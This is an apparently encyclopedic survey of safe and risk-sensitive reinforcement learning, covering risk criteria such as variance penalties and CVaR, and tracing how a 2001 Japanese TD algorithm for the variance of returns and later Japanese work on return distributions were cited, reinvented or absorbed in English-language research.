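# Safe and risk-sensitive learning in research outside English

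## What safe and risk-sensitive learning is, and how language divides its literature

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries can wreck a robot or bankrupt a firm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning, in use, or both. It overlaps with risk-sensitive learning, whose methods optimise more than the average reward, such as the spread of the results or the worst of them. Researchers have written about both in Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Russian as well as in English. How much of that work reached English-language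 readers does not show how good it was.

### Learning from trial and error

A robot carries parts from a storeroom to a workbench. Its situation at any moment (in the storeroom, on the ramp, at the top of the stairs) is the state, and the moves it can make are its actions. Each action brings a reward, which is a single number. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The return is the sum of future rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9. The value function gives a policy's average return from each state.

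The agent has to estimate these values from experience. It could finish each trip and then correct its forecasts against the outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes the correction after every step, with the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in brackets is the TD error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the car is behind a slow truck and the driver expects another 10; the whole stretch from the highway finally takes 23. A method that waits for the outcome finds an error of 8 minutes, but only on arrival. TD learning finds an error of 5 minutes while the car is still behind the truck: 10 spent, plus 10 expected, minus the 15 forecast. With α = ½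 the two methods raise the old forecast by 4 and 2.5 minutes.

Both methods estimate a mean. A good surprise and a bad one of equal size move the estimate equally far in opposite directions, and over many trips they cancel.

### What the average conceals

Suppose the robot has two routes. The ramp always gives a return of 10. The stairs are quicker and give 11 on 99 trips out of 100, but on the remaining trip the robot falls and the return is −89. (The trips are short, so γ can be 1.) The average for the stairs is 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 89 = 10, the same as for the ramp, so an agent that compares averages has no reason to prefer either. In practice it may come to prefer the stairs. The chance of 100 trips by the stairs without a fall is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after such a run the agent's estimate for the stairs is near 11.

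Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and observed that most reinforcement learning researchers had not yet considered the alternatives. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of two policies, one that returns 311 + 2γ on average but 44 + 2γ at worst, and another that always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy, which gains 1 on average but can return 266 less than the second.

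### The main criteria of risk

Each alternative to the average replaces it with another summary of the return, or adds a condition to it. The two routes come out differently under each:

| Criterion | What the agent maximises | Ramp | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[G] | 10 | 10 |
| Worst case | the lowest possible G | 10 | −89 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | E[G] − λVar(G) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Quantile, 5% level | the return q at which P(G ≤ q) first reaches 5% | 10 | 11 |
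| CVaR, 5% level | the mean of G over the worst 5% of outcomes | 10 | −9 |
| Constrained MDP, a fall costing 1 | E[G], with expected cost at most b | 10, at cost 0 | 10, at cost 0.01 |

Heger's own proposal was the worst case. It comes with an algorithm, Q̂-learning, modelled on Q-learning, the TD method that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Heger stated it for costs; in terms of rewards the update is

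Q̂(s, a) ← min{Q̂(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)}.

The estimate starts high and can only go down, so a single fall permanently lowers the robot's estimate for the stairs. This is often too cautious. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge with random disturbances and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger had also suggested a milder version that ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen α. This is close to a quantile criterion, and is an early example of one idea getting several names.

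The variance penalty goes back to Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, which *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites for the formula. A related criterion in control theory is the exponential utility (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], which Howard and Matheson applied to MDPs in 1972. For small β it is roughly E[G] + (β/2)Var(G), so a negative β penalises variance. Variance treats returns above the mean the same as returns below it, and García and Fernández add that it can understate rare, severe losses. Finding the best policy under a mean-minus-variance objective is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Even so, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that manufacturers still prefer the criterion because engineers already think in terms of process variability and want one parameter they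 can interpret.

A quantile criterion, which finance calls value at risk, sets a loss level that the agent exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability. *R2L* (2025) writes it as a point on the distribution of returns, which is the form used in the table. The stairs have the best value there because the probability of a fall is 1%, within the permitted 5%. The severity of the fall has no effect, so a loss of 89 and a loss of 89,000 give the same quantile. At a level of 0.5%, the value for the stairs drops to −89. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) describes the measure as non-convex and combinatorial, which also makes it awkward to compute with.

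Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this blind spot by averaging over the tail. For the stairs, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% that are falls and 4% that are ordinary trips, so the mean is (0.01 × −89 + 0.04 × 11)/0.05 = −9. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that when the agent applies CVaR at every step, the number of samples it needs grows with 1/τ², where τ is the fraction of outcomes in the tail, so halving the tail quadruples the samples. They also prove that no fixed number of samples guarantees a near-optimal policy when the utility function behind the criterion gives some losses a value of minus infinity. The pure worst-case criterion has a utility function of this kind, and any outcome with a probability above zero can determine it.

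A constrained MDP maximises average return and sets separate limits for safety. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as maximising J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ, where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is its expected total cost of type i, and bᵢ is the limit. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.02, the robot may always use the stairs. If the limit is 0.005, it may use them on half its trips. The limit applies to the average, so the cost of a single trip can still exceed it. Gu and colleagues also list a stricter variant, which requires the total cost to stay under the limit with at least a set probability.

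Any measure that summarises the return can also be applied at different times. Mortensen and Talebi distinguish a static form, which measures the risk of the whole return once, from a recursive form, which measures it again at every step. Two papers on "CVaR reinforcement learning" may therefore solve different problems. A static criterion can let the agent pass through very dangerous states as long as the total risk is acceptable, and a plan that was optimal at the start may no longer look optimal halfway through. Recursive criteria avoid that inconsistency and keep the step-by-step equations that TD learning relies on, but they sometimes make the agent too cautious.

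None of this makes the agent safe while it is learning. An agent that explores at random has to enter a dangerous state before it can learn that the state is dangerous. García and Fernández therefore distinguish a second family of methods, which change how the agent explores. In these methods, a designer supplies initial knowledge or demonstrations, a teacher gives advice, or the agent uses a measure of risk to choose what to try.

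### Where the work appears

Japan's main platform for academic journals is J-STAGE, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body, has run since 1999. It began with three journals and reached 4,000 in May 2024 (JST, *J-STAGE celebrates its 25th Anniversary in 2024*, 2024). About half of the country's academic societies use it (JST, *Mid- to Long-term Strategy for J-STAGE Aimed at Journal Promotion in Japan*, 2024). According to a JST presentation (2024), it held 4,100 titles and 5,752,137 articles, including proceedings, on 1 November 2024. The share of journals that are free to read is over 80% on the Japanese slide and about 90% on the English one.

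Articles that are free to read can still be missing from the databases that researchers search. The title list on J-STAGE marks publications covered by Scopus, a large commercial citation database. It marks some of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's journals but leaves three of the society's publications unmarked: a journal, a magazine and a proceedings series. A search of Scopus alone would miss those three.

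CNKI, a subscription service, holds Chinese journals, theses and conference papers. A government institute in South Korea runs KoreaScience for the journals of Korean academic societies. Russian articles are spread across eLIBRARY.ru, the mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru and the journals' own archives. Several Soviet journals were also regularly translated into English, which makes their articles far easier to trace.

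An article's language often differs from that of the country where its journal is published. Heger, who also issued a technical report on risk at the University of Bremen, presented the worst-case algorithm in English at an international conference. Some Japanese journals publish articles in English, but the usual indexes may omit them. Articles in Japanese, Chinese or Korean with an English abstract are more common. *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*, is typical. Its title, abstract, keywords and table captions are in both Chinese and English, but its 19 pages of argument are in Chinese. An English search can find such a paper, but a reader who does not know Chinese cannot check its assumptions. JST only recommends that journals on J-STAGE provide English abstracts, so some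 Japanese articles lack them.

### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attackers. Chen and colleagues survey how an adversary can corrupt an agent's observations, rewards, actions, environment or policy, and how to defend against such attacks. Their keyword 安全性 becomes "security" in English. The standard Chinese name for safe reinforcement learning, 安全强化学习, begins with the same two characters, so a search for 安全 and "reinforcement learning" returns surveys of both attacks and safe exploration. The English version of Chen and colleagues' abstract translates the same Chinese word in two ways, with "security vulnerabilities" near the beginning and "safety research" at the end.

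Like the Chinese term, German *Sicherheit* and Russian *безопасность* cover both safety and security. Korean usually separates 안전 (safety) from 보안 (security), and Japanese tends to borrow the English word for computer security. English has separate words, but research in English still mixes the two subjects. Gu and colleagues, for example, collect five definitions of safety, among them never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, obeying human wishes, and always being able to return to an earlier state. They also count avoiding adversarial attacks as part of safe reinforcement learning.

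Terms for risk vary just as much within English. García and Fernández list three names for the variance penalty alone: the variance-penalised criterion, the expected value-variance criterion and the expected-value-minus-variance criterion. Recursive risk is also called iterated, nested or dynamic risk. A keyword search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a literature lacks an idea.

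### Missed, reinvented or absorbed

Deciding what happened to an idea requires comparing texts. One work anticipates another only if their assumptions match and their results match in substance, even if the notation differs. A method for static CVaR does not anticipate one for recursive CVaR, and a theorem for a known MDP does not anticipate an algorithm that learns without a model. Notation can also mislead. García and Fernández say that positive values of the risk parameter β mean risk aversion, but on the same page they give a formula in which negative values do.

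A journal's publication year is only a rough guide to which work came first. *Acta Automatica Sinica* received Chen and colleagues' survey in April 2020, accepted it that September and printed it in January 2022. When two papers were published a year or two apart, submission dates, conference versions and theses can show that the work in the later paper came first.

The last test is whether a citation, translation, shared author or research visit links the English-language work to the earlier result. If an English-language paper builds on that result and such a link exists, the idea was absorbed. If a later paper reaches the same result from the same assumptions with no visible link, the idea was probably reinvented, but this remains provisional because researchers can learn of a result in conversation and never cite it. An idea counts as missed when English-language research has neither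 a close equivalent nor any visible uptake. This conclusion is the easiest of the three to overturn, because one overlooked paper can be enough.

The nine cases open to these tests, from a Japanese algorithm of 2001 to current Chinese and Korean research, are those whose texts can be inspected, so they are not a random sample. Work that survives only in an undigitised report, or behind a subscription with no English abstract, is the most likely to have been missed and the least likely to be among them. The share of missed ideas in these nine is therefore weak evidence of the share in the literature as a whole.

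## Learning the variance of returns: a Japanese algorithm of 2001 and its later versions

An agent that weighs its average return against the variance needs an estimate of both from every state. The simplest way to estimate the variance is to run many complete trials from each state and measure the spread of their returns, but this takes a lot of data. Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi (2001), in *TD Algorithm for the Variance of Return and Mean-Variance Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an update that learns the variance after every step, much as TD learning does for the mean. The ten-page paper was published in Japanese in the *Transactions of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers later obtained the variance by a different method, at first without citing the Japanese work. Then in 2018, a group based at the University of Alberta published a more general method,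 but did not note until the second version of their paper that the 2001 algorithm was its simplest case.

### An update for the variance

Let G be the return from state s and G′ the return from the next state s′, so that G = r + γG′. Let V(s) be the mean of G and v(s) its variance. Subtracting V(s) from G, and adding and subtracting γV(s′), gives

G − V(s) = [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ[G′ − V(s′)].

The first bracket is the TD error, δ. The gap between the actual return and the forecast is therefore the surprise of this step plus the discounted surprise of everything that follows. Squaring the right-hand side produces δ², γ²[G′ − V(s′)]² and a cross term, 2γδ[G′ − V(s′)]. The cross term averages to zero: in an MDP the future depends only on the state the agent has reached, so G′ − V(s′) has a mean of zero whatever δ was. What remains is

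v(s) = E[δ² + γ²v(s′)].

A Bellman equation expresses a quantity at one state in terms of the same quantity at the next state. For the mean return, the equation is V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The equation for the variance has the same form, with δ² replacing the reward and γ² replacing the discount factor. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

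TD learning can therefore estimate both. After a move from state i to state j, the agent applies the usual correction to the mean and a matching one to the variance:

V(i) ← V(i) + ηδ

v(i) ← v(i) + η[δ² + γ²v(j) − v(i)]

The step size is written η here because the 2001 paper uses α for the weight on variance. Suppose the reward is 5, γ = 0.8, V(i) = 10, V(j) = 7, v(i) = 150, v(j) = 200 and η = 0.1. The TD error is 5 + 5.6 − 10 = 0.6, so the mean rises to 10.06. The target for the variance is 0.36 + 0.64 × 200 = 128.36, almost all of it from the next state, and the estimate falls from 150 to about 147.8. If the reward had been −25, the TD error would have been −29.4 and its square about 864, and the variance estimate would have risen to about 234.

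The convergence theorem covers a fixed policy and a table with a separate entry for each state. The estimates converge to the true mean and variance with probability 1 if the agent keeps returning to every state and the step sizes satisfy Σηₜ = ∞ and Σηₜ² < ∞. The first step-size condition lets the updates overcome any starting error, and the second makes the noise die away. Steps of 1/t meet both, but a constant step of 0.1 meets only the first, so its estimates keep fluctuating. The update for the mean V never uses the variance v, so V converges on its own. As it does, the variance update becomes ordinary TD learning with a settled reward and discount.

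The theorem covers only the long run, which is a limitation for safety. On the robot's stairs, the TD errors around the true mean of 10 are +1 for an ordinary trip and −99 for a fall. Their squares average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,801 = 99, which is the correct variance. During a run of trips without a fall, however, V drifts towards 11, and both δ and the variance estimate shrink towards zero. The estimate therefore doesn't reflect the risk of a rare accident until the agent has had one.

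### Why mean minus variance is hard to optimise

Sato and colleagues combined the two estimates into the agent's objective, V − αv, where α is the weight on the variance penalty. Improving the policy state by state, as Q-learning does, fails for this objective because the best policy may not be stationary, meaning that it may not apply the same rule every time the agent reaches a given state.

A machine with a single state shows the problem. Each day it can run slowly and earn exactly 4, or run fast and earn 5 on average with a variance of 10, independently of other days. With γ = 0.8, always running fast raises the mean return by 5, and the equation for v gives a variance of 10/(1 − 0.64), or about 27.8. At α = 0.2 the penalty is about 5.6, so always running slowly scores better. But income t days ahead is weighted by 0.8ᵗ and its variance by only 0.64ᵗ, so from the fifth day the extra income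 outweighs the penalty. Running slowly for four days and fast from then on scores about 1.1 more than always running slowly.

No stationary policy can follow that plan, because the machine is in the same state every day. Choosing the speed at random each day does not help, because every such mixture scores lower than running slowly every day. If the agent recalculated on the fifth morning, it would abandon the plan in favour of another four slow days.

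Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the difficulty to the lack of a principle of optimality, the property that the rest of a best plan is also a best plan. Step-by-step algorithms depend on this property. The variance also contains the square of the mean, so it is not linear in the probabilities of different histories. The mean and the second moment E[G²] are linear in them, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to build exact and approximate algorithms for some versions of the problem.

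Sato and colleagues' algorithm, VPD-GPI, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods give each action an adjustable probability and shift the probabilities in small steps in the direction that improves the objective. VPD-GPI uses the two TD estimates to evaluate the current policy. The direction is harder to calculate than for the mean alone, because changing the policy alters both how often each transition occurs and the forecasts against which the agent measures its surprises, and both affect the variance. Because the steps are small, the method can also settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

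Sato and colleagues tested their algorithms on a machine-maintenance task with three states and rewards of 5, −1 and −25, so one occurrence of the worst outcome cancels five of the best. Because the probabilities were known, they could calculate the theoretical variances by finding V and then solving three linear equations for v. They could then compare these with the learned variances, which is a stronger check than seeing whether the estimates settle. When they ran VPD-GPI with several values of the weight α, the learned policy depended on α, and near α = 0.20 it chose actions partly at random.

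That random policy has two possible explanations. A mixture may have scored best among the stationary policies of this task, or the competing policies may have had nearly equal scores at that weight, which would leave a gradient method with little slope to follow. In the one-state machine above, a mixture is never the best choice, so a random result does not by itself show that randomness is useful. The experiment is good evidence that the updates are correct, but a task with three states provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a large problem.

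### Equations that already existed

The equation for v was not new in 2001. *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982), which is missing from the 2001 paper's reference list, had already given formulae in English for the variance and higher moments of the discounted return. Sobel also discussed the obstacles to using the variance formula in an algorithm that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but did not supply a way to learn the variance from experience. The formulae require a model with known transition probabilities, while the TD update needs only the states and rewards that the agent observes.

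The list also omits *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (Filar, Kallenberg and Lee, 1989). This gap is less serious because the paper penalises a different quantity, the variability in the stream of rewards. A machine that earns 10 and 0 on alternate days, without fail, has rewards that vary widely but a return with no variance. The two quantities are easy to confuse in a search. The Japanese paper's title, *報酬の分散を推定するTDアルゴリズムとMean-Variance強化学習法の提案*, uses the word for reward, 報酬, where its English title has "return".

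Japanese operations researchers had also studied variance in MDPs and published their work in English. *A Minimum Average-Variance in Markov Decision Processes* (Kadota, 1997) builds on a 1987 paper by Masami Kurano and a 1971 paper by Petr Mandl in the journal *Kybernetika*. All three papers use the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return. Their measure of risk is the average-variance, which is the variance of the total reward over n steps, divided by n, as n grows.

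Mandl's device was to construct a second MDP whose mean reward equals the variance in the original one. In Kadota's version, the reward in this second MDP is

Σⱼ p(j | i, a)[h(j) − Σₖ p(k | i, a)h(k)]²,

where p(j | i, a) is the probability that action a leads from state i to state j, and h(j) is the relative value of starting in j. For an action that is optimal on average, the quantity in brackets is exactly the TD error of the average-reward problem. The constructed reward is thus the expected square of the TD error, the same ingredient that drives the 2001 update. The resemblance is close but the assumptions differ: these authors assume a known model, and they do not discount.

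Kurano and Kadota also avoid the trade-off that makes V − αv awkward, because they minimise variance only among policies that already achieve the best average. Kadota proves that when the number of states is finite and the expected time to return to some reference state is bounded, a stationary, deterministic policy is enough to minimise the average-variance among these policies.

*Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (*Kybernetika*, 2017) credits Mandl, Jaquette and Sobel with starting the study of reward variance in Markov chains. The operations research tradition it describes was available in English throughout, but a machine-learning researcher in Japan could overlook it as easily as one elsewhere could overlook a paper in Japanese.

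### Second moments and large state spaces

A table with one entry per state is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable weights. In the linear version, the estimate for a state is a weighted sum of its features, such as its distance from a wall.

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, brought linear function approximation to the variance. This January preprint cites Sobel, and also Morimura's work on the whole distribution of returns, but its reference list does not contain the 2001 paper. The method takes an indirect route through the second moment, M(s) = E[G²], which satisfies

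M(s) = E[r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′)].

The preprint treats tasks that end, without discounting (γ = 1). The agent learns the expected return V and the expected squared return M together, and computes the variance as M − V². The Bellman equations for V and M contain no squares of either, so they form a linear system. This linearity allowed Tamar and colleagues to prove that their algorithms converge even when a weighted sum of features cannot represent the true values exactly.

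They tested the method on a simulated pinball maze in which a ball bounces between obstacles on its way to a target and loses 1 point per step. The state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. The algorithm used 3,000 runs to map the standard deviation of the return across the maze. For comparison, they also measured it by brute force, with 500 runs from each point, or 1,250,000 in all. An area just before the first turn was riskier than the point farthest from the target, although the mean return fell with distance. The value function alone would not have shown this higher risk, which is the practical reason for learning the variance.

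The indirect route can produce impossible negative variances, because it subtracts one estimate, V², from another, M. In a chain of 30 states, Tamar and colleagues obtained negative variances for the last two and had to add a constraint to prevent this. The tabular update of 2001 has a target that is a sum of non-negative terms, so its estimates never become negative if they start at zero or above and the step size is at most 1.

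The conference version appeared in June 2013 as *Temporal Difference Methods for the Variance of the Reward To Go*. The longer journal version, *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2016), includes discounting and a test on pricing financial options. In its introduction, Tamar and colleagues write that the 2001 paper by Sato and colleagues had proposed TD equations for the mean and variance without function approximation, and that its non-linear equation left it "not clear" how to handle large state spaces. In the conclusion, they cite the same paper for the idea of using a variance estimate to guide policy improvement.

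The doubt about large state spaces is reasonable but somewhat too strong. Writing out E[δ²] in the equation for v introduces the square of V, so V and v do not form a linear system together. If the agent learns V separately, however, δ² is a number it observes at each step, and the equation is linear in v. Tamar and colleagues had used a similar separation in their own preprint, where the multistep version of the method solves for V first and inserts the result into the equation for M. An inaccurate V still distorts the squared errors.

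### The same update in 2018

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, returned to learning the variance directly. Their January preprint uses two TD learners. The first learns the mean, and its squared error becomes the reward for the second, which learns the variance. The preprint cites Sato and colleagues, but only as one of four works that used variance to manage risk. For earlier direct methods, it mentions only a 2012 paper by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, and it calls its own result "the first general Bellman operator directly for the variance".

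The conference version later that year corrects this by dropping the claim to be first. In the introduction to *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance of the Return*, Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues recognise the algorithm of Sato and colleagues as the simplest instance of their own, with a fixed discount, no traces and learning only about the policy in use. But they still write in the abstract that, for tables of states, "our method is still novel". This is consistent with the introduction if "our method" means the full version with all its options, but someone who reads only the abstract would wrongly conclude that nobody had already published the basic update for tables.

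Sherstan and colleagues identify a second Japanese use of the simplified algorithm, by Sakaguchi and Takano, who published in English in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2004. They treated the variance learner's discount as a free parameter instead of setting it to γ². They used the variance to set the "temperature" of the agent's choices, which controls how often it tries actions that look inferior. The agent could then adjust how much it explored when its circumstances changed, without a preset schedule.

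Most of the options that the 2001 algorithm lacked come from a 2016 paper in which Martha White and Adam White added them to the second-moment method. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recently visited states, which lets one prediction error correct the estimates for several of them. The related λ-return mixes actual rewards with the agent's own forecasts, in proportions set by a number λ between 0 and 1. For its variance, the discount becomes γ²λ² instead of γ². Off-policy learning estimates the results of one policy while the agent follows another. To compensate, it weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the chosen action. Discounts that vary with the state let one formula cover tasks that end and tasks that continue.

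With equal step sizes, the direct and indirect updates are almost the same. In the worked example above, the second-moment method starts with M(i) = 250 and M(j) = 249 and gives a variance of 147.832, while the direct method gives 147.836. The difference is the square of ηδ. Sherstan and colleagues also found that the two methods behaved similarly with matching step sizes in a chain of four states with random rewards. When the step size for the mean was ten times that of the other learner, the indirect estimate fell well below zero before recovering, because V² grew faster than M. The direct estimate approached the correct value smoothly.

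The direct method's advantage was less uniform in other tests. When the researchers deliberately held the value estimates at wrong levels, the average of the indirect method's estimates was closer to the truth, but the individual estimates were much more scattered, and the direct method had the smaller mean squared error overall. For this situation, they also proved that if the squared error in V and a measure of its accumulated effects are both at most ε, the error in the variance is at most 3ε. The 2001 theorem needs no such bound because it assumes that V eventually becomes exact.

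The most relevant test of the 2016 doubt, that the direct method's update might not extend to large state spaces, used linear function approximation on a 30-state random walk from Tamar and colleagues' own work. Sherstan and colleagues gave both methods the step size that worked best for the indirect method, yet the direct method was far more accurate over 100 runs. The update therefore worked with features instead of a table, at least on this problem. However, thirty states is not a large space, and the formal results in the 2018 paper cover only tables.

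The direct method may have a bigger advantage where accidents are severe. Sherstan and colleagues give the example of a simulated helicopter that loses a million points in a crash. The square of that return is 10¹², so a 1% error in the second moment changes the variance estimate by 10¹⁰. The direct method squares only the part of the return that the agent did not expect. However, Sherstan and colleagues did not run the helicopter task, and the agent's first crash would still produce an enormous squared error.

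### What each paper repeated and what it added

| Work | Already available | New |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, 2001 | Sobel's equation for the variance | A TD update that needs no model, its convergence theorem and VPD-GPI |
| Sakaguchi and Takano, 2004 | The 2001 update | A free discount for the variance, and exploration that depends on it |
| Tamar and colleagues, 2013 and 2016 | Sobel's second-moment equation, and the aim of learning variance by TD | Linear function approximation with proofs, and a constraint against negative variances |
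| White and White, 2016 | The second-moment method | Traces, off-policy learning and state-dependent discounts |
| Sherstan and colleagues, 2018 | The 2001 update and White and White's options | The combination of the two, an error bound and a systematic comparison |

The 2001 paper probably reinvented Sobel's equation, judging by the tests used for the nine cases. The assumptions and the result match, and the reference list shows no link. The algorithm in the 2013 preprint learned a different quantity through a different equation, so the preprint did not reinvent the 2001 update.

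The Alberta case is less clear, but reinvention with a later acknowledgement describes it better than absorption. The preprint already cited the Japanese paper in January 2018, which would normally suggest absorption. However, it also claimed priority for the equation on which that paper is based, so the idea cannot have come from there. Counting citations would have made the preprint look like evidence that the 2001 algorithm was in use.

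Language can explain only part of this. The J-STAGE page is free to read and has an English title. The abstract, which is in English even on the Japanese version of the page, describes a TD algorithm for estimating the variance of return. A specialist can recognise the update, a line of algebra, without knowing Japanese.

Sato and Kobayashi also published in English. *Variance-Penalized Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Averse Asset Allocation* (Sato and Kobayashi, 2000) applied the variance penalty to investment. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Variance Penalized Markov Decision Problems* (Sato and Kobayashi, 2001), a companion to the Japanese paper of 2001, appeared that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. English-language researchers did find the companion, and Gosavi (2009) cites it as a policy-gradient approach to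 the problem that Filar, Kallenberg and Lee had posed. But the ICML paper deals with average reward per step, so a reader who knew only that paper would not have seen the update for discounted returns.

Researchers in Japan have continued to work on mean-variance learning and now publish their main results in English. In *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues, including Morimura, seek policies whose expected reward cannot be raised without more variance. Most of them worked at financial firms.

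Researchers now credit the variance updates to papers that came after the 2001 algorithm. A thesis, *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), presents the direct method as more recent than the second-moment one. That is correct for the version with the λ-return, but the basic direct update came before the basic second-moment update. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) cites the 2016 paper by Tamar and colleagues when introducing variance as a classical measure of a policy's risk, and estimates it through the second moment. It also gives a number of observed transitions that suffices to estimate both the mean and the variance within a chosen error, which the 2001 convergence theorem could not provide.

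## Learning the whole distribution of returns: Japanese research published in English

A mean and a variance do not show how bad the worst outcomes are. The robot's return on the stairs has a mean of 10 and a variance of 99. A bell curve with the same mean and variance would put one trip in 20 below −6.4, and would make the return of −89 from a fall practically impossible. An agent that knows the whole distribution of its returns can calculate any risk criterion from it, such as a quantile or a CVaR.

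In 2010 Tetsuro Morimura of IBM Research in Tokyo, with Masashi Sugiyama and three other colleagues at Japanese universities, published two ways to learn the distribution of returns, both in English. *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML, describes a method that keeps a set of sample returns for each state. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, describes one that fits a standard curve instead. Seven years later a group at the AI company DeepMind brought the approach into the mainstream of the field and cited both papers.

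### A Bellman equation for distributions

Let F(x | s) be the probability that the return from state s is at most x. If the next reward is r, the whole return is at most x exactly when the rest of it is at most (x − r)/γ. With a reward of 5 and γ = 0.8, for example, a return of at most 9 requires a remainder of at most 5. Averaging over the possible rewards and next states gives

F(x | s) = E[F((x − r)/γ | s′)].

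Morimura and colleagues named this the distributional Bellman equation. The parametric paper has a version for the density p, the height of the probability curve at x:

p(x | s) = (1/γ) E[p((x − r)/γ | s′)].

Discounting squeezes the curve, and the factor 1/γ restores its area to 1.

An agent that needs only a quantile must still learn the whole distribution, because no such equation links the quantile at one state to the same quantile at the next. Suppose half the trips lead to a state where the return is always high, and the other half lead to a second state. The overall 5% quantile is then the second state's 10% quantile, which can't be calculated from its 5% quantile. The best and worst cases are exceptions, which is why Heger could learn the worst case directly.

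### Sample returns as particles

The nonparametric method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It stores K numbers, called particles, for each state, and each particle represents one possible return. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it picks a random particle of s and overwrites it with r + γv, where v is a random particle of s′. If r = 5, γ = 0.8 and v = −20, the new particle is −11. The agent repeats this αK times per step, so α acts as a learning rate. Ordinary TD learning moves a single estimate part of the way to its target, whereas this method replaces some particles entirely, so a very low return is stored as a separate value instead of being averaged with the others.

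The agent can then estimate CVaR by averaging the lowest particles. If the stairs have 1,000 particles, of which 10 are falls, the lowest 50 have an average of −9, the correct value. With few particles the estimate is unreliable, because 20 independent draws would contain no falls about 82% of the time.

Morimura and colleagues measured error by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. If the agent keeps replacing the particles of one state while those of all other states stay fixed, the average gap between that state's curve and its Bellman target is at most about 0.87/√K when K, the number of particles, is large. For 1,000 particles this is under 0.03. The result covers only one state at a time, and they left the question of whether the whole table converges to later work.

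The experiments used a row of 14 states with an exit at each end. Moving left earned 0 and moving right earned −1, except that reaching the right-hand exit earned 30. The researchers used a random policy and compared the learned distribution with the true one after 500 steps, averaging over 500 runs. The method worked well when it also passed particles back over several steps, with λ near 0.95, much as eligibility traces do in TD learning.

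Morimura and colleagues also used the same row of states to test CVaR as a criterion for choosing actions. To improve exploration, their agent maximised the average of its best outcomes rather than its worst. Reaching the good exit from the start state takes nine moves with a reward of −1 each before the reward of 30, so an agent that avoids early losses may never find it. Their agent at first averaged only the top of the return distribution, then included more of it until, at step 3,000, it was maximising the ordinary mean. Morimura and colleagues also define a cautious version that uses the lower tail, but did not test it, and they warn that the optimistic agent may get stuck in states with very noisy rewards.

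### Fitting a curve

The parametric method stores two or three numbers for each state and action. Morimura and colleagues derived it for three families of curves: the Gaussian, or bell curve; the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails; and a skewed Laplace distribution, whose two sides can differ. After each step the agent forms a target curve by discounting the next state's curve and shifting it by the reward. It then adjusts its own curve to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The adjustment follows the natural gradient, which accounts for how much a change in each parameter alters the curve. Learning was much less stable with ordinary gradients.

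For the Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the updates are

μ ← μ + (α/γ)δ

σ ← σ + (α/γ)[δ² + γ²σ′² − σ²]/2σ,

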